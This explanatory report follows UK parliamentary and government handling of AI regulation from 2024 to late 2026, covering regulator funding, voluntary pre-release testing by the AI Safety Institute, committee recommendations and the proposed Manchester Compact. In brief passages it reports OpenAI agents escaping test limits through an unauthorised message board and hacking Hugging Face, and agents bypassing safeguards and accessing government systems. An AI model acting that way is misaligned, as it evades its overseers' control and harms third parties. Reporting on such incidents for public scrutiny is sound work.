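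In the same paper, the department promised to "analyse and review potential gaps" in regulators' powers, and its new risk team was to look for dangers that those powers didn't cover. The committee welcomed this as the analysis it had requested, but the department had not set a completion date or committed to publishing the results. The committee told the next government to finish the work, publish the results and legislate quickly if they showed a need.

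### Who could settle an overlap?

The competition authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority already worked together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, to which the government had given £2 million. But AI affected many regulators outside the forum, and Clark pointed out to Donelan that its members chose themselves. Donelan said she was open to other forums if gaps appeared. Munby added that regulators concerned with employment or education would meet to discuss AI without needing a formal structure.

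The department had promised a steering committee of officials and key regulators by spring 2024, to share knowledge and coordinate their work. The MPs recommended that this body also be able to give regulators guidance and, where necessary, "direction" when their responsibilities overlapped. They wanted the gap analysis to include proposals for joint investigations, a simpler way to refer cases and more information sharing.

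This would have helped with cases such as the White Paper's hiring tool, which concerned three regulators. But the committee also wanted the steering committee to respect regulators' independence. A regulator gets its duties from Parliament, and a group containing government officials could not simply order it to drop a case or start one. A power to direct regulators would probably have needed an Act, so the committee's own policy of waiting made its recommendation difficult to carry out.

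### Was £10 million enough?

The February paper included £10 million to help regulators develop expertise and tools for dealing with AI. The committee called this "clearly insufficient". The government had asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April, and the committee calculated that an equal split would give each about £714,000, or 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in the UK.

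The comparison shows how much richer a large developer is than the bodies that may have to investigate it. A company with those revenues can pay for lawyers and technical experts for as long as a dispute lasts. But the comparison does not show how much money the regulators needed. Microsoft's turnover includes sales that have little to do with AI, the government had not proposed an equal split, and the £10 million was not the regulators' whole budget for AI. A better calculation would start with the work each regulator had to do. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year to employ, £714,000 pays for seven for a year, which might be plenty for a small regulator but would cover little of Ofcom's work.

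The sum also seems small next to the government's other spending. The government had announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, ten times what it offered all the regulators together. The department planned to have more than 270 people working on AI in 2024.

Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told the committee that the Treasury had held Ofcom's budget cap flat in cash terms for many years, and that Ofcom would need new resources if ministers asked it to do more on AI. It was already taking on extensive new duties under the Online Safety Act. The committee recommended more money and suggested a levy on industry. A levy might have helped regulators that depend on government grants, but Ofcom already charged the companies it regulated. To let Ofcom spend more, the Treasury would also have had to raise the cap.

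### Testing by consent

For frontier AI, the government relied on the AI Safety Institute, which could not compel developers to do anything. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their models for the most extreme risks before release. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the committee that relying on companies alone would mean letting them mark "their own homework". But the institute did not certify models as safe, and companies still decided when to release them.

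In December Donelan said that the institute had tested some earlier models but not the next generation, because none was ready. In February her department reported that testing had begun. In the Commons on 17 April 2024, she declined to confirm which models the institute would test before release. Two days later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute pre-release access, to a Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March, and Meta had released Llama 3 the day before the article. In May the institute published test results for five models, all already available to the public.

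The committee said the reports would be a serious concern "if true". It asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, describe the tests and summarise the results. It also asked whether developers had made changes afterwards or had refused a request to make them. If any company had denied access, the committee wanted the government to name it and publish the company's reasons. Clark made naming such companies one of his main demands in the committee's press release. Computer Weekly asked the department whether it had tested all the models covered by the agreement, and received no reply.

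Publicity was the only penalty available without a law, and a company that expected ministers to publish every disagreement might share less with the institute, or take longer to share it. However, the government had said it would consider legislation if it lost confidence that all the relevant companies would honour their voluntary commitments. Politico reported that three of the four developers it named had not provided the promised access nearly six months after Bletchley, but only ministers and the companies knew whether this was true. Without the disclosures that the committee requested, Parliament could not judge whether the government's own condition for legislating had been met.

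## What did the next government do with the recommendations?

Labour won the July 2024 election and told the committee in January 2025 that it would legislate on the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not done so, and ministers were arguing that an international agreement should come first. By then a new prime minister had abolished the department that made the promise, and two other parliamentary committees had asked for much stricter rules than the science committee had.

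### A promise to legislate

Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 repeated the aim in softer language but did not include an AI bill. Ministers gave more detail in their reply to the committee's final report, and the committee published that reply on 10 January 2025.

Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, counted 62 recommendations and a response to each. According to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, ministers said they would shortly consult on a "highly targeted" law that put binding requirements on a handful of developers. Three days later the UK government published *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), its response to 50 proposals for making Britain a leading AI power. In the foreword the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". Based on that document,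 Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025.

The bill the committee had wanted in 2023 would have put a duty on regulators, while Labour's would put duties on developers. That was an improvement if the aim was to influence how companies build AI. For most other uses of AI, ministers said existing regulators were best placed to apply the rules, which was close to the Conservative position. Labour's law would probably not have changed the rules for a firm selling biased recruitment software.

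The consultation did not open that spring. In a debate on 8 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The member said ministers had promised the rules for that session of Parliament, but the session was nearly over and nobody had seen a policy. The member also objected that companies had to prepare for rules that might be burdensome without knowing what they were.

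The delay continued into the next session. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October the government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Eight requests and their outcomes

The table follows eight of the committee's main requests. "Not established" means that the outcome is unclear, so the government may have acted.

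| Request in May 2024 | Government's answer in January 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Be ready to pass an AI law | Agreed that a law was needed and promised a consultation | No law; ministers want international agreement first |
| Publish the criteria that would trigger legislation | Not established | Not established |
| Review the approach every quarter and report to Parliament | Not established | Not established |
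| Publish the analysis of gaps in regulators' powers | Said existing regulators were usually best placed; decision on publication not established | Not established |
| Let a steering committee direct regulators when their work overlaps | Pointed to a new Regulatory Innovation Office to help them work together; power to direct not established | Not established, but a parliamentary committee found in September that no single body coordinated AI regulation |
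| Give regulators more money, perhaps through an industry levy | Promised funding for AI expertise; answer on a levy not established | Not established |
| Make all public bodies disclose their algorithmic tools | Compulsory for central departments and a first group of about 85 other bodies | Not established |
| Name the models AISI tested and the developers that refused access | Said many details were commercially sensitive | Full disclosure not established; access still voluntary |

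The trigger criteria for legislating and the quarterly reviews would have been most useful after the plan for a law stalled, when Parliament needed a way to judge whether the delay was still justified. Without published criteria, MPs have to raise that question one incident at a time.

Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who had succeeded Clark as chair, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, on 4 September 2026 about an incident in July. Several OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They had then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In the letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments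 were still sufficient.

The government gave a fairly detailed answer about the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a format public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools in a published register. The committee wanted every public body to use it. Whittaker reports that ministers made it compulsory for central government first, recommended it to the wider public sector and said they would explore ways of enforcing it. The requirement did not cover councils or police forces, although some of the committee's most specific evidence on bias concerned police use of facial recognition.

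Ministers also reported a new Central AI Risk Function, which carried out part of the White Paper's plan for central monitoring. According to SCL, it was to work with the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and help departments reduce AI risks. The Regulatory Innovation Office's tasks, by contrast, included updating regulation and speeding up approvals. This would help a company waiting for permission to sell a product more than a person trying to challenge an automated decision.

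### Testing still depends on consent

When the committee asked for the names of models and developers, ministers replied that AISI was working with several developers but could not publish many of the details. In late 2024, however, AISI and its American counterpart published results from tests they had run before the release of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The committee had also wanted to know which developers, if any, had refused to cooperate, but such reports identify only those that did cooperate.

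In its January reply, the government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing through an Act of Parliament. This would have made the institute harder for a later government to close, but would not by itself have given the institute a right to examine anything. Wiggin quotes the stated purpose as strengthening the institute's role in "leading voluntary collaboration" with developers. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and by late 2026 it still had no statutory powers.

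In 2026 the institute's access also came to depend on the US government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph, that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, and had then reversed that decision. In 2024 the committee had worried that companies might break their promises, but naming those companies would have done little about a request from the White House. A British law might not have solved the problem either, since an American company would then have had to choose between obeying that law and following its own government's request.

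### The committee loses its department

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and the government announced that it would abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office, the culture department and an enlarged business department would divide the work. Narayan kept responsibility for AI in a more senior post, attending Cabinet and working in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

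Select committees normally follow departments, so the department's closure meant the Commons had to rearrange its committees too. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that MPs would agree the change on 14 September. The committee would return to its earlier name, the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit would cover only the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. The committee already uses that name on its page *Machinery of government changes* (2026), which has transcripts from a hearing on 15 September about the closure.

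Onwurah remained chair, and the committee could still write to ministers about AI. But it no longer shadowed a department responsible for AI policy or had a formal role in following up the 2024 recommendations. Most of that work passed to the new Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne.

### Two committees ask for more

The first of the stricter reports, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), came out on the day of the Commons reorganisation. The committee of MPs and peers had held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions since July 2025. It found the law "patchy and confused" and said that powerful developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations that used their systems, though those organisations were often less able to find or prevent a fault. It had heard about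 software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and about systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

Their remedy was an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out the main parts:

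- Parliament should ban some uses outright, after a public consultation on which ones.
- Other systems with a high risk of harming human rights should need approval in advance.
- Everyone in the supply chain, from designer to user, should have to check for unacceptable risks.
- A single independent regulator should set codes of practice, take complaints and punish wrongdoing.

In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had wanted to keep the existing regulators and coordinate them better, but the human rights committee thought coordination was not enough. A single place to complain would clearly help the rejected job applicant in the White Paper's example. But the data protection and equality regulators would presumably keep their own duties, so the applicant's case could involve four bodies instead of three, and the bill would have to specify which of them decides.

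The two committees also differed on human review. The 2024 report had recommended it for decisions such as hiring, but the human rights committee said the mere presence of a person was not meaningful involvement.

Byrne's committee concentrated on frontier AI. On 13 October it heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The earlier inquiry had taken no evidence from OpenAI. Byrne's committee agreed its first report four weeks after the hearing and published it on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members belonged to the governing party.

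That report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's framework. Several concern the period before a model is released. The government had no legal right to see a model and no power to restrict or halt its deployment. Developers did not have to provide evidence of safety first or have their claims independently verified. The committee also wanted tighter controls on models that a company uses internally before release, because a model can escape a test or gain access to other computers even if it is never sold.

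Other gaps were that developers did not have to report incidents, people had inadequate routes to compensation when something went wrong, and whistleblowers had too little protection. The members also asked for stronger safeguards on irreversible releases. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical settings that let others run it, cannot take them back.

Byrne's committee differed most clearly from the 2024 committee on testing. The earlier committee had wanted more openness about voluntary access. Byrne's committee considered voluntary access inadequate in itself, because it guaranteed neither access to new models before release nor action if AISI and a company disagreed about safety. Byrne's committee also drew up its own list of gaps for frontier AI instead of asking the government for one.

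Events probably explain much of the change. *Guardrails for growth* refers to AI agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. In May 2024 MPs had mainly discussed what such systems might do. Still, Byrne's committee did not think a law on developers would be enough, and proposed combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also acknowledged that any British law would face a serious difficulty because American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction.

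### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Burnham answered some of these points on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said it was "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham sounded more certain in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), where he said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

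His proposal was the Manchester Compact, an agreement that Britain would seek while it held the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. He offered four principles as a starting point:

- People keep control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
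- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine and science, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Byrne told Burnham that these principles echoed his committee's report. They do on incident reporting and independent checks, but the first principle is vaguer than the corresponding recommendation. Burnham said people must be able to intervene, but did not say whether a British minister or regulator should have the legal power to stop a release. Byrne also asked whether the companies would cooperate, and said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

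Burnham announced several measures at home. He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government would also pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services and some technology firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered an attack that Burnham thought AI tools had made possible. But the duties he described concern the security of organisations that might be attacked, and would not give AISI a right to test a new model.

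In a BBC interview on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models and explained why the government did not want to legislate alone. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports his argument that companies in the United States and China do most of the work on frontier AI, so a British law would have limited effect and Britain might lose access to their models. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that such a law was "not something any one country could pass". Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British bill.

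Reynolds had a point, because Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the EU, and a developer facing an awkward British test could release its model elsewhere first. Britain would then go without the model's benefits for a time but still face its effects on cybersecurity. National rules can also do little to control a Chinese model that anyone can download.

The argument is weaker as a reason for having no law at all. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in 2025, and the main American developers still sell their models there. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where Parliament can regulate it. Some of the gaps that Byrne's committee identified, such as protection for whistleblowers who work in Britain, could be closed without agreement from the US or China. The government also promised in January 2025 to impose binding rules on frontier developers,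 even though most of them were already foreign.

Critics also doubt that principles will change what companies do. "Principles are not laws," the journalist Shehab Khan said after Burnham's statement, in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026). Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, had argued in September that people needed legal protection before the risks became reality. A compact may take a year or more to negotiate, and Parliament would probably then have to legislate for Britain to enforce it.

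Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but argues that Britain needs the United States and China to join. Most of the companies that Reynolds said a British law could not control are also based there. An agreement without the two countries would not resolve his objection, and Britain would have gone another year without a law of its own.
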